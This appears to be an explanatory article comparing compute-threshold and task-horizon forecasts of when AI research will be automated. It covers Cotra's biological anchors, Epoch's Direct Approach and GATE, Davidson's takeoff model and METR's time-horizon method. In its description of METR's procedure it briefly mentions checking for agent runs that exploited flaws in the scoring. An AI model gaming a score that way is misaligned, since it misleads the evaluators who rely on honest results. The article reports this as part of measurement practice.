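# Comparing task-horizon and compute-threshold forecasts of when AI research will be automated

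## Two ways to date the automation of AI research

AI research consists of designing AI systems, writing their code, running experiments and interpreting the results. AI already does part of this work, and some forecasters try to estimate when it will do nearly all of it. They care about the date because AI that does AI research can help build its own successors, so progress may speed up from then on.

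Their quantitative forecasts mostly take one of two forms. A compute-threshold forecast starts from an estimate of how much computation a sufficiently capable system would need, and dates the milestone to when that much will be available. A horizon-based forecast starts from the trend in the length of tasks that AI agents (systems that carry out a job over many steps, for instance by writing and running code) can complete, and extends it to a length the forecaster considers sufficient. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey of the field for the RAND Corporation, treat compute models and extrapolating measured trends as separate methods. They credit compute models with being based on physical quantities such as chips and dollars, and trend extrapolation with being based on observed performance.

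The two forecasts are several years apart. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published a forecast based on compute in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expect AI to take over all of a leading company's AI research during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down. Some of the gap may come from the nine months between the forecasts, and some from the different events they cover.

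### The two quantities

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run, in which a model learns from data, is the total number of FLOP it uses. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. The article is a retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, the best-known compute-threshold forecast.

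Raw FLOP understate progress, since developers keep finding ways to get more out of each one. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes this algorithmic progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference year. If better methods let a developer match last year's model with a third of the computation, a run of 10^25 FLOP this year counts as 3 × 10^25 effective FLOP in last year's terms. Astral Codex Ten cites estimates that training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and that each FLOP becomes 3.0 times as useful, which multiply to make effective compute grow about 10.7-fold a year. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, use a round figure of ten.

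Nobody knows the efficiency part of that number well. The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is that software alone raises efficiency about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Treating the gain as a single multiplier is also a simplification, because the value of an improvement can depend on the size of the run. In one comparison, the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also points out that efficiency means reaching equal capability with less compute, so effective compute is undefined until someone picks a measure of capability.

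The other quantity is the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that an AI agent should complete with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

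### What counts as automation

Forecasters also differ in which event they try to date. Cotra forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Sarma and colleagues note that later authors often define this as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, or as the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour. Under either definition, the milestone depends on how the rest of the world adopts the technology, so a company could automate its own research well before growth figures show any effect.

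The AI Futures Project uses narrower milestones inside a single company. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines one of them, the Automated Coder, as AI for which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more precise definition for calculations. If a present-day company removed all its human coders and let the AI use 5% of its computing power, the work would have to go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI.

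This still leaves people to decide what to work on. The group calls that skill research taste, which means setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. A Superhuman AI Researcher must qualify as an Automated Coder and also match the research taste of the company's best researcher, using 1% of the company's computing power. It therefore cannot arrive before the Automated Coder, and the gap between the two has to be forecast separately.

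The definition of "superhuman AI researcher" has changed. In AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, an earlier work from the same group, the term meant an AI that could do the job of the best human researcher faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. The newer definition requires only that the AI match the productivity of the best people, without the extra speed and numbers. Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026 for a "superhuman AI researcher" therefore refer to different events, and the one forecast in 2025 is harder to reach.

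Kwa's milestone at METR is 99% automation of AI research and development, meaning that AI can do 99% of the tasks. Kwa assumes that AI finishes its share so quickly that only the human share takes time. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work, people can then finish all of it 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, or twice as fast at 50% and 100 times as fast at 99%. Research as a whole speeds up by less, because it also needs computing power for experiments. In this model the fraction approaches 100% but never reaches it. The milestone covers research as well as coding but leaves some tasks to people, so it is probably harder to reach than the Automated Coder and easier than the Superhuman AI Researcher. That ordering is rough, since Kwa does not model coding and research taste separately.

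These differences can affect a forecast more than anything else in it. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between two milestones that sound nearly alike.

### The shared formula

Underneath, both kinds of forecast have the same three ingredients: a present level, a growth rate and a required level. If a quantity stands at *P* today and grows by a factor *g* every year, then after *t* years it stands at *P* × *g*^*t*. Setting that equal to the required level and solving for *t* gives

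years = log(required / present) / log(annual growth)

with any base for the logarithms, as long as it is the same above and below. Astral Codex Ten describes the last step of the biological anchors method as "simple division", and on a logarithmic scale it is.

To illustrate the compute-threshold method, suppose the largest training run today uses 10^26 effective FLOP, automating AI research requires a run of 10^32, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. The required run is a million times larger than today's largest, which is six tenfold increases, so reaching it would take 6 years.

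The time-horizon example, again with illustrative inputs, assumes that agents have a horizon of 12 hours, that the horizon doubles every 4 months, and that AI could automate research once its horizon reached a working month of 167 hours. Three doublings a year multiply the horizon by 8. The required horizon is about 13.9 times the present one, so reaching it would take log(13.9)/log(8) ≈ 1.27 years, or about 15 months. This equals about 3.8 doublings of 4 months each.

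The horizon inputs resemble real measurements from earlier in 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's data file lists Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, at about 12 hours, with a doubling time of about 129 days. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites it for a horizon of about a work week and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. At that pace, a 40-hour horizon would grow to the same working month in a little over seven months. No measurement of current agents settles whether a working month is the right threshold.

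Because the forecasts depend on logarithms, an error in the growth rate can matter more than an error in the threshold. At tenfold annual growth, overestimating the required compute by a factor of ten makes the forecast only one year too late, whereas an error in the growth rate lengthens or shortens the entire wait. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who later extended Cotra's model, expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the 6-year wait in the example becomes nearly 11 years. For task horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and noted a possible acceleration since 2024. If the doubling time is seven months instead of four, the 15-month wait becomes 27 months.

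Actual forecasts don't assume constant growth. The AI Futures Project lists reasons the horizon trend could slow down or speed up. Investment or chip production may fail to keep pace, AI may speed up its own development, and each doubling may be easier than the last, which is what forecasters mean by superexponential growth. In Kwa's model at METR, software improves faster as AI takes over more of the research. These changes replace *g* with a growth rate that varies over time, and usually require a computer simulation. The forecaster still has to specify the current level and how much further progress is needed.

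### Where the two methods part

Compute-threshold forecasts extrapolate the amount of computation used to develop AI, while task-horizon forecasts extrapolate a measure of what AI can do. Computation is easier to predict because companies plan and pay for data centres years ahead, but the forecaster must then estimate what abilities a given amount of it will produce. The time horizon already measures ability, but only on a particular set of software tasks, and its past trend is not in itself a reason to expect the trend to continue.

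The methods also rely on different evidence for the required level, and neither has much. Cotra drew on comparisons with the human brain. Sarma and colleagues object that estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude, and that the step from brain-equivalent compute to general intelligence is an undemonstrated assumption. A horizon-based forecaster asks instead how long a task an AI must manage before a company could do without its engineers, and answers largely by judgment. For example, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), co-author Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. With a steady doubling every 4 months, that revision brings the date forward by about six months.

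A few months earlier, in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Kokotajlo had wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. At the same steady pace, the two are only about ten doublings, or three and a half years, apart. A more serious problem, which Lifland and colleagues raised in August, is that it is unclear whether *any* finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. If none does, steady doubling never reaches the milestone, and the formula has no target horizon from which to calculate a date.

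When data cannot determine a quantity, a forecaster has to supply a prior, a probability distribution over its possible values. For example, a forecaster might spread their belief about the required compute evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 10^28 and 10^36 effective FLOP. If effective compute starts at 10^26 FLOP and grows tenfold per year, it reaches the required level in 2 to 10 years, and the width of that range comes entirely from the prior.

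The two methods overlap. The original AI Futures Model used time horizons to set the effective compute required for an Automated Coder, then dated the milestone by when that compute would arrive. *GATE*, a model of AI and the economy (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), goes straight from the stock of effective compute to the range of tasks AI can automate. Kwa, at METR, starts from a guess that AI could do between a quarter and a half of AI research and development in January 2026, rather than from the brain or time horizons. The automated share then rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Depending on where the curve's steepness falls within Kwa's range, moving from 50% to 99% requires from about a thousand to more than 200 million times as much effective compute. Kwa calls these inputs "basically educated guesses".

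Both methods use the same arithmetic, so their forecasts can differ only because of their milestones and inputs. It is unclear whether they would give the same dates for the same milestone, or how far a good year for AI agents should move each forecast. A longer measured horizon becomes the new present level in a horizon-based forecast, but it has no obvious place in a compute-threshold forecast unless it changes the forecaster's estimate of how much compute is required. Critics say that compute models mostly restate their authors' priors as a date. Following a measured trend may not fully avoid this problem, because the forecaster still has to choose where the trend must end.

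## Estimating how much computation would be enough

No one has trained an AI system that can take over AI research, so no one can measure how much computation that takes. Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to infer the amount from the human brain, and researchers at Epoch AI later tried to infer it from how language models improve as they grow. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, kept Cotra's estimate and asked how fast developers would reach it once AI did part of the research.

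### The biological anchors report

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single model whose many copies would amount to transformative AI (TAI). She first estimated how much computation the training run would have taken with the methods of 2020, allowing researchers two to five years to work out the details. Then she estimated when someone could pay for it. Most of her effort went into the requirement, for which she used this formula:

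training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

*F* is the computation the model performs per subjective second. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to the report, describes a subjective second as the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is the time it takes to process three or four words, however fast the chips run. *H* is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds. *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a neural network learns, and *K* × *P*^α is how many horizons of experience a network of that size needs.

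For *F*, Cotra started from an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second. She multiplied this by ten, to get 10^16, because the AI designs of 2020 seemed cruder than evolution's.

Cotra estimated the number of parameters, *P*, from the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. These typically perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and a model working at human speed would run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. A model doing 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would then have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. The constants *K* and α come from data on how much experience existing models of different sizes need. With her central value of 0.8 for α, a network ten times as large needs about 6.3 times as much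 experience.

Cotra works through a smaller problem that shows the formula in use: training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. She assumes a network somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 billion parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, and a horizon of one hour. With *K* at 1,700, this gives

3,600 × 10^11 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

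The run would have cost $200 million at 10^17 FLOP per dollar, an optimistic price for 2020. Cotra was not surprised that nobody had spent that much on a model that learns video games.

### Effective horizon length

The effective horizon length is the amount of experience a model must process, on average, before the training procedure can measure whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. When a language model predicts the next word, the prediction can be scored almost immediately, so the model's horizon is about a second. If a model worked on a research project for a subjective year and received a single grade at the end, its horizon could be as long as a year.

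Training consists of many small changes, and each needs evidence about whether it helped. In Cotra's formula, *K* × *P*^α is the number of pieces of evidence needed to train a network of a given size. Each piece takes *H* subjective seconds to collect, where *H* is the horizon, and each second requires *F* FLOP, so the total computation is proportional to *H*. If a blank frame were inserted after every real frame of a video game, the model would have to process twice as many frames to learn the same thing, and training would require twice as much computation. Similarly, a horizon of a year requires about 32 million times as much computation as a horizon of a second. Cotra assumed this strict proportionality and had no experiments on year-long horizons to check it against.

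The effective horizon can be much shorter than the task. A match of Dota, a team strategy game, takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program learned to play it well with a horizon of about 2 minutes, largely because its skill at fast combat made up for mediocre long-range strategy. The effective horizon also has little to do with METR's time horizon, which measures the tasks an AI agent can complete after training. An agent could have a METR horizon of a week even if its developer trained it mostly on feedback that came within seconds.

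Cotra considered any horizon length from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. Her argument for long horizons starts with how much more experience machines need than people to learn. GPT-3 read the equivalent of about 3,000 years of text, and DeepMind's AlphaStar played 400,000 subjective years of the game StarCraft, whereas human professionals train for a few years. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Cotra doubted that researchers could write such an efficient learning algorithm by hand, so they would have to use meta-learning, in which ordinary training finds a model that has its own, better way of learning. Evolution did something similar with animals, and feedback came about once a generation, which meant months or years for the relevant ancestors. It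 might take about as long to tell which of two similar models learns better.

Cotra also gave reasons why the horizon might be much shorter. A human supervisor can reward a promising step long before the final result arrives. A long chain of reasoning may consist of short steps that a model can learn one at a time, and what it learns on short problems may carry over to long ones. She expected developers to get better at such methods, making horizons of a few minutes more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. Her model leaves out this improvement, although she thought a more accurate version would include it.

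Real training would mix feedback at many timescales, and the average timescale is very sensitive to the mixture. In one of Cotra's examples, a fixed share of the training data goes to skills that play out within a second, the same share of what remains goes to the next-longest timescale, and so on up to 32 years. An 80% share gives an effective horizon of 15 minutes, while a 20% share gives 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long. Cotra had no measurement for choosing between the two shares.

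She therefore split the possibilities into three ranges and spread her probability evenly across each on a logarithmic scale. The short range runs from 1 second to about 17 minutes, the medium range from about 17 minutes to about 12 days, and the long range from about 12 days to about 32 years. Their midpoints on that scale are roughly 32 seconds, 9 hours and 1 year.

### Six anchors and a weighted mixture

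Each horizon range gives one hypothesis about how much computation is required, and Cotra added three more based on other biological quantities. The medians below are in FLOP and assume 2020 algorithms. The weights are her probabilities that each hypothesis describes the smallest training run that would work.

| Hypothesis | Source of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
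| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
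| None of these | More than the evolution hypothesis implies | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime figure starts from 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 10^24 FLOP in total. Cotra "somewhat arbitrarily" raised it about a thousandfold, to 10^27, because existing models needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. A later correction moved the median to 10^28.

For the genome hypothesis, Cotra kept the brain's rate of computation but replaced the 3 × 10^14 parameters with 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in human DNA. Evolution selected among compact genomes that each code for a large brain, and perhaps human designers could search the same way, though she doubted they could do so quickly. She found the genome more useful as a hint about how little of a model's training would need long-delayed feedback. She assumed horizons of 1 to 32 years, so the median is higher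 than the short-horizon median despite far fewer parameters.

The evolution estimate assumes that a typical ancestor had a nervous system about the size of a nematode worm's, equivalent to 10^4 FLOP per second, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Multiplying their combined 10^25 FLOP per second by the roughly 10^16 seconds since neurons appeared gives 10^41 FLOP. Cotra counted only nervous systems and left out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, and *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* questions whether she justified the omission.

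Some of these distributions included amounts of computation that companies could already afford. Cotra reasoned that if a training run that small were enough, somebody would probably have done it already, or at least made a lot of money by trying. She therefore ruled out everything below 10^23 FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, and reduced the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, with smaller reductions for larger values. This removed about 30% of the probability from the lifetime distribution and 10% from the short-horizon one, and barely changed the others.

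She set the weights by working down from the largest requirement. She gave a 90% probability that the evolution amount or less would be enough, partly because machines had learned to recognise objects and control movement with far less computation than evolution had used. She gave an 80% probability that the long-horizon amount or less would be enough. She assigned a combined 35% to the three hypotheses with the smallest requirements, 30% to the medium horizon, 15% to the long horizon and 10% to evolution.

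Cotra could see someone lowering the 80% to about a third, which alone would push the median of the whole mixture above the long-horizon hypothesis. With her own weights, the median is in the medium-horizon range, at very roughly 10^34 to 10^35 FLOP. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that the full distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

### When a developer could pay for it

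To get a date, Cotra compared the falling requirement with a rising budget. The probability that a transformative model is affordable by year *Y* is the probability that

*R* / *A*(*Y*) ≤ *D*(*Y*) × *C*(*Y*)

*R* is the computation required with 2020 algorithms, and *A* is the factor by which better algorithms have since reduced it. *D* is how many dollars a developer would spend on its largest training run, and *C* is how many FLOP each dollar buys. Cotra used a single best guess for the budget in each year, so almost all of the spread in her dates comes from the spread in *R*.

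Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* collects Cotra's reasons for the other three numbers. Cotra guessed that the largest run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040, reasoning that large technology companies had $50 billion or more in cash and could borrow several times that for an attractive enough project. She capped long-run spending at 1% of the largest country's annual output, by analogy with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

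She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years. According to Epoch AI, she expected it to level off after falling by a factor of a million. She had not consulted any hardware experts, and thought these forecasts were the most likely in her report to be "knowably mistaken".

Cotra researched algorithmic progress less than any other part of her forecast. Her main evidence was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained several image classifiers and found that the computation needed for a fixed level of accuracy had halved about every 16 months. Researchers had been optimising directly for tests like that one, which nobody could do for a transformative model, so Cotra assumed a slower halving time of 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the hypothesis. She said there was "massive room for judgment" in that adjustment.

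In a rough calculation for 2040, whether $100 billion would buy enough computation depends on the guess about feedback. If a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and the price of computation halved every 2.5 years, a dollar would buy about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP by 2040, and $100 billion would buy 2.6 × 10^30. By then, better algorithms would have reduced the short-horizon median to about 10^29 FLOP, well within the budget. The medium-horizon median would be about 3 × 10^31 FLOP, roughly 12 times what the budget would buy, and the long-horizon median would be about 10^35, nearly 40,000 times what it would buy.

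Over the whole mixture, Cotra's model gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. She rounded the median to 2050 for transformative AI itself, and moved it to 2040 two years later.

Hadshar tested how much the date depends on the model's budget side, which covers spending, hardware prices and algorithms. About 30 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, had answered questions close to Cotra's inputs in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. When Hadshar replaced Cotra's guesses with their median answers, the probability for 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the median date moved to around 2090. Most of the change came from slower growth in spending and a slower fall in hardware prices. Two of the forecasters' answers were already wrong by 2023. They expected the most expensive training run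 by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, which developers had already exceeded, though it was too early to tell whether Cotra's $1 billion for 2025 would be closer. Both they and Cotra had also misjudged how much computation a dollar would buy, but her updated figure from 2022 was closer. The tournament had no question about the 2020 training requirement, so Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution.

Measurement therefore plays a mostly peripheral role in the biological anchors report. Researchers have measured the size of the genome, the proportions of existing networks, past chip prices and past gains in algorithms. They have also measured the scaling constants, but on models far smaller than the one in question. Cotra had to judge how a brain compares with a neural network, how long the horizon is, how much weight each hypothesis deserves and how long each trend will last. Critics have focused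 on the comparison with the brain.

### Scaling laws instead of the brain

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, which estimates the computation required without relying on biology. It starts from how language models predict text. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss measures how poorly those probabilities fit text that people wrote. As developers use more training compute, the loss falls along a fairly smooth curve, known as a scaling law, towards a minimum that reflects how unpredictable human writing is.

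The distance between a model's loss and the floor also measures how easily someone could tell the model's writing from a person's. It equals the average evidence per token that an ideal judge gets, when reading human text, that a person and not the model wrote it. The evidence adds up over a passage, so the judge needs roughly

*k* ≈ ln(odds) / (*L*(*C*) − *L*∞)

tokens to reach a verdict. *L*(*C*) is the loss of a model trained with *C* FLOP, *L*∞ is the floor, and "odds" is how sure the judge wants to be. If the loss is 0.01 above the floor and the judge wants odds of ten to one, *k* is 2.3/0.01, or 230 tokens.

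The forecaster then chooses a valuable task, such as writing a scientific paper, and estimates how much compute it would take to train a model whose papers a human expert could not distinguish from a scientist's. The argument is that such a model could do the scientist's work. Human judges miss much of the evidence in a text, so the forecaster also has to guess how many times more text they need than an ideal judge would to tell the model from the scientist. Barnett and Besiroglu treated the result as an upper bound on the compute needed, because an AI system may be able to do a job long before it can imitate the people who do it.

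The result depends heavily on those choices because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Under the scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model, halving the gap between a model's loss and the lowest possible loss takes about 90 times as much compute. Suppose a paper is 20,000 tokens long and a human judge needs 50 times as much text as an ideal one. The model must then write 400 tokens before an ideal judge reaches odds of ten to one that a model wrote the text, which requires about 2 × 10^34 FLOP under this law. If the human judge needs only 10 times as much text, the requirement rises to nearly 10^39 FLOP.

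The scaling law is based on measurements and is much closer to present-day AI than a count of nematodes is. But the calculation extends it at least ten orders of magnitude beyond the runs that DeepMind fitted it to. The calculation also relies on judgment about how long the passage should be, how skilled the judge should be, and whether a model that can imitate a paper could do the research. The best argument that it could is that a model can only write up an experiment convincingly if it can predict the result. But training a model to predict that well may take far more computation than a useful research assistant requires.

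### Davidson's model of automated research

Both of these methods treat the requirement as a fixed target. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, studied what happens as AI approaches that target. His end point was artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He set the central requirement at about 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He used Cotra's distribution for his simulations, so his work adds no independent evidence about how much computation is enough.

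Davidson's main new quantity was the effective-FLOP gap, the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AGI and the amount needed to train AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that companies would find it profitable to put the AI to work and could do so within a year. AI at the 20% level could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. Davidson considered the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. He avoided 5% because a single success such as self-driving cars might reach it, and 50% because the world might already have changed drastically by then.

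Davidson's best guess was that AGI would take 10^4 times as much effective compute as AI at the 20% level, though he considered anything from 10 to 10^8 times plausible. If AGI takes 10^36 effective FLOP, AI at the 20% level would then take 10^32. He described such estimates as guesses "weakly informed" by evidence from machine learning and biology.

The speed at which developers cross the gap depends on three things that multiply together:

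effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Here "software" means the efficiency of the training algorithms, with 2020 as the baseline. Because the three multiply, their growth rates add:

*g*(effective compute) = *g*(software) + *g*(FLOP per dollar) + *g*(dollars spent)

Davidson estimated that, with human researchers alone, effective compute would at first grow about fivefold a year. Growth would slow to about 2.5-fold a year once the largest training run used so many of the world's AI chips that it could no longer grow by taking a larger share. At an average of half an order of magnitude a year, a gap of four orders of magnitude would take 8 years to close.

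Automation shortens the time needed to reach enough compute. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the work of improving software and chips. More research gets done, so software and chips improve faster, which makes effective compute grow faster and lets AI take over more tasks. Extra economic output from automation also pays for larger training runs.

Davidson described this loop with standard tools from growth economics. In their usual form, the total research effort is

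research = (Σ *a*ᵢ *x*ᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *x*ᵢ is the amount of work that people or AI do on task *i*, and *a*ᵢ is how much that task matters. The exponent ρ expresses how well one task can stand in for another. When ρ is negative, a task that AI cannot do holds up the rest, however much work AI does elsewhere. Research then raises software efficiency at a rate of

*g*(software) = *c* × research^λ × software^(−β)

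where *c* is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the research effort less than doubles the rate of progress, for instance because teams duplicate each other's work. A positive β means that each further improvement is harder to find. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends on whether automation adds research effort faster than the remaining improvements get harder.

Davidson added these pieces one at a time. Modeling human investment more fully, with more bottlenecks, raised the estimate from 8 years to about 12, and including automation lowered it to about 5. He then ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from his ranges. The median time from 20% to 100% of tasks was 2.9 years, but it was under 0.8 years in 10% of runs and over 12.5 years in another 10%.

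The median fell partly because the inputs are linked. If AGI needs only 100 times as much effective compute as today's largest run, the gap still ahead cannot be a factor of 10,000. With a low requirement, developers can also speed up more by devoting a larger share of the world's chips to one run. In this framework, a forecaster who lowers the requirement therefore expects both earlier AGI and faster progress in the final stretch before it.

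For tasks within software and hardware research, the median was 4.3 years, longer than for the economy as a whole. Davidson thought such research would probably be easier to automate than other work, so it reaches the 20% point earlier, when automation is not yet speeding up progress much. This is the closest his model comes to dating the automation of AI research, although it also includes chip design.

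The feedback also affected the final date. Davidson's median year for AGI was 2043, against 2053 for the biological anchors model, even though both used the same distribution of computation requirements. He attributed the difference to automation, higher maximum spending, and the possibility that developers could automate everything sooner by using enormous amounts of computation to run AI systems. He also expected AGI to lead to far more capable systems in less than a year.

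Past growth rates of spending, hardware and software had been measured, but Davidson still had to decide how long they would last. The size of the gap and the order in which AI would take over tasks were also judgments. The model leaves out shortages of training data and delays in deploying new systems, and Davidson adjusted his own forecast by eye to allow for such omissions. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also from Epoch AI, introduces a website where visitors can enter their own values.

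### Compute inside a model of the economy

Davidson's model includes the economy mainly as a source of money for AI. *GATE*, which Epoch AI published in 2025, keeps the same chain from computation to automation but models the economy in more detail. It is an integrated assessment model, a type best known from climate economics, where it links emissions, temperatures and economic output. In GATE, investment buys chips and better algorithms, which raise effective compute and so let AI do a larger share of tasks. Automation raises output, some of which is reinvested in AI.

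GATE differs most clearly from Cotra's method in how it models spending. Cotra projected the cost of the largest training run and capped it at 1% of a country's output. In GATE, investment depends on its expected returns, so the prospect of automating a large part of the economy can justify heavy spending years in advance. Adjustment costs limit how suddenly spending can rise. Doubling the number of chip factories in one year costs much more than doubling it over ten, so even an investor certain of the returns will spread the spending out.

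Growth in GATE is semi-endogenous, which means new ideas come from research within the model and get harder to find as they accumulate. Davidson made the same assumption about software and hardware. Users can change GATE's parameters and test policies in an online version, which makes it better suited to comparing scenarios than to producing a single date.

Economists can set many of GATE's economic parameters from long records of investment, wages and output. They have no such record for the curve that links effective compute to the share of tasks AI can do, because no AI system has yet reached the curve's upper end. Whoever runs the model has to supply that part of the curve, and modeling investment carefully cannot correct a threshold that is wrong by several orders of magnitude.

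## Measuring the length of tasks AI can complete

METR measures AI capability directly, rather than inferring it from compute, by asking how long a task takes a person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) justifies using length by noting that agents often had the skills for each step of a job but failed when they had to string many steps together.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

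The first suite contains 170 tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as recognising which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come from a collection called HCAST and take between a minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven are eight-hour machine-learning research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of 30. Software scores every task.

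To measure how long the tasks take people, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience and generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* draws on more than 800 of their attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the durations of its successful attempts, so a task completed once in one hour and once in four hours has a human time of two hours. For 21 tasks without human timings, the researchers used their own estimates.

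Each agent then tries every task several times, about eight in the original paper and six in METR's later evaluations. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. For the RE-Bench problems, this is the average score of people who worked on them for seven to nine hours. METR also checks for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks per model.

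METR next fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time of the task, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The probability is 80% when (*t* / *h*)^β equals a quarter, so the 80% horizon is *h* × 4^(−1/β). In the original paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. An agent with a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a β of 0.86 would have an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes and would succeed at a fifth of ten-hour tasks.

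The time horizon comes from fitting one smooth curve to tasks that take people anywhere from seconds to hours, but real results are less regular. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours and on about half of those that take four to sixteen, according to a LessWrong discussion, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. Failures on tasks shorter than a minute can also flatten the fitted curve and lower the 80% horizon, although they are weak evidence of how a model performs on tasks that take hours.

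The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic trends on models released up to March 2025, but exponential growth fitted much better than either.

### How to read a two-hour horizon

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go. An agent with a two-hour horizon therefore usually runs for less than two hours. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task. A long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

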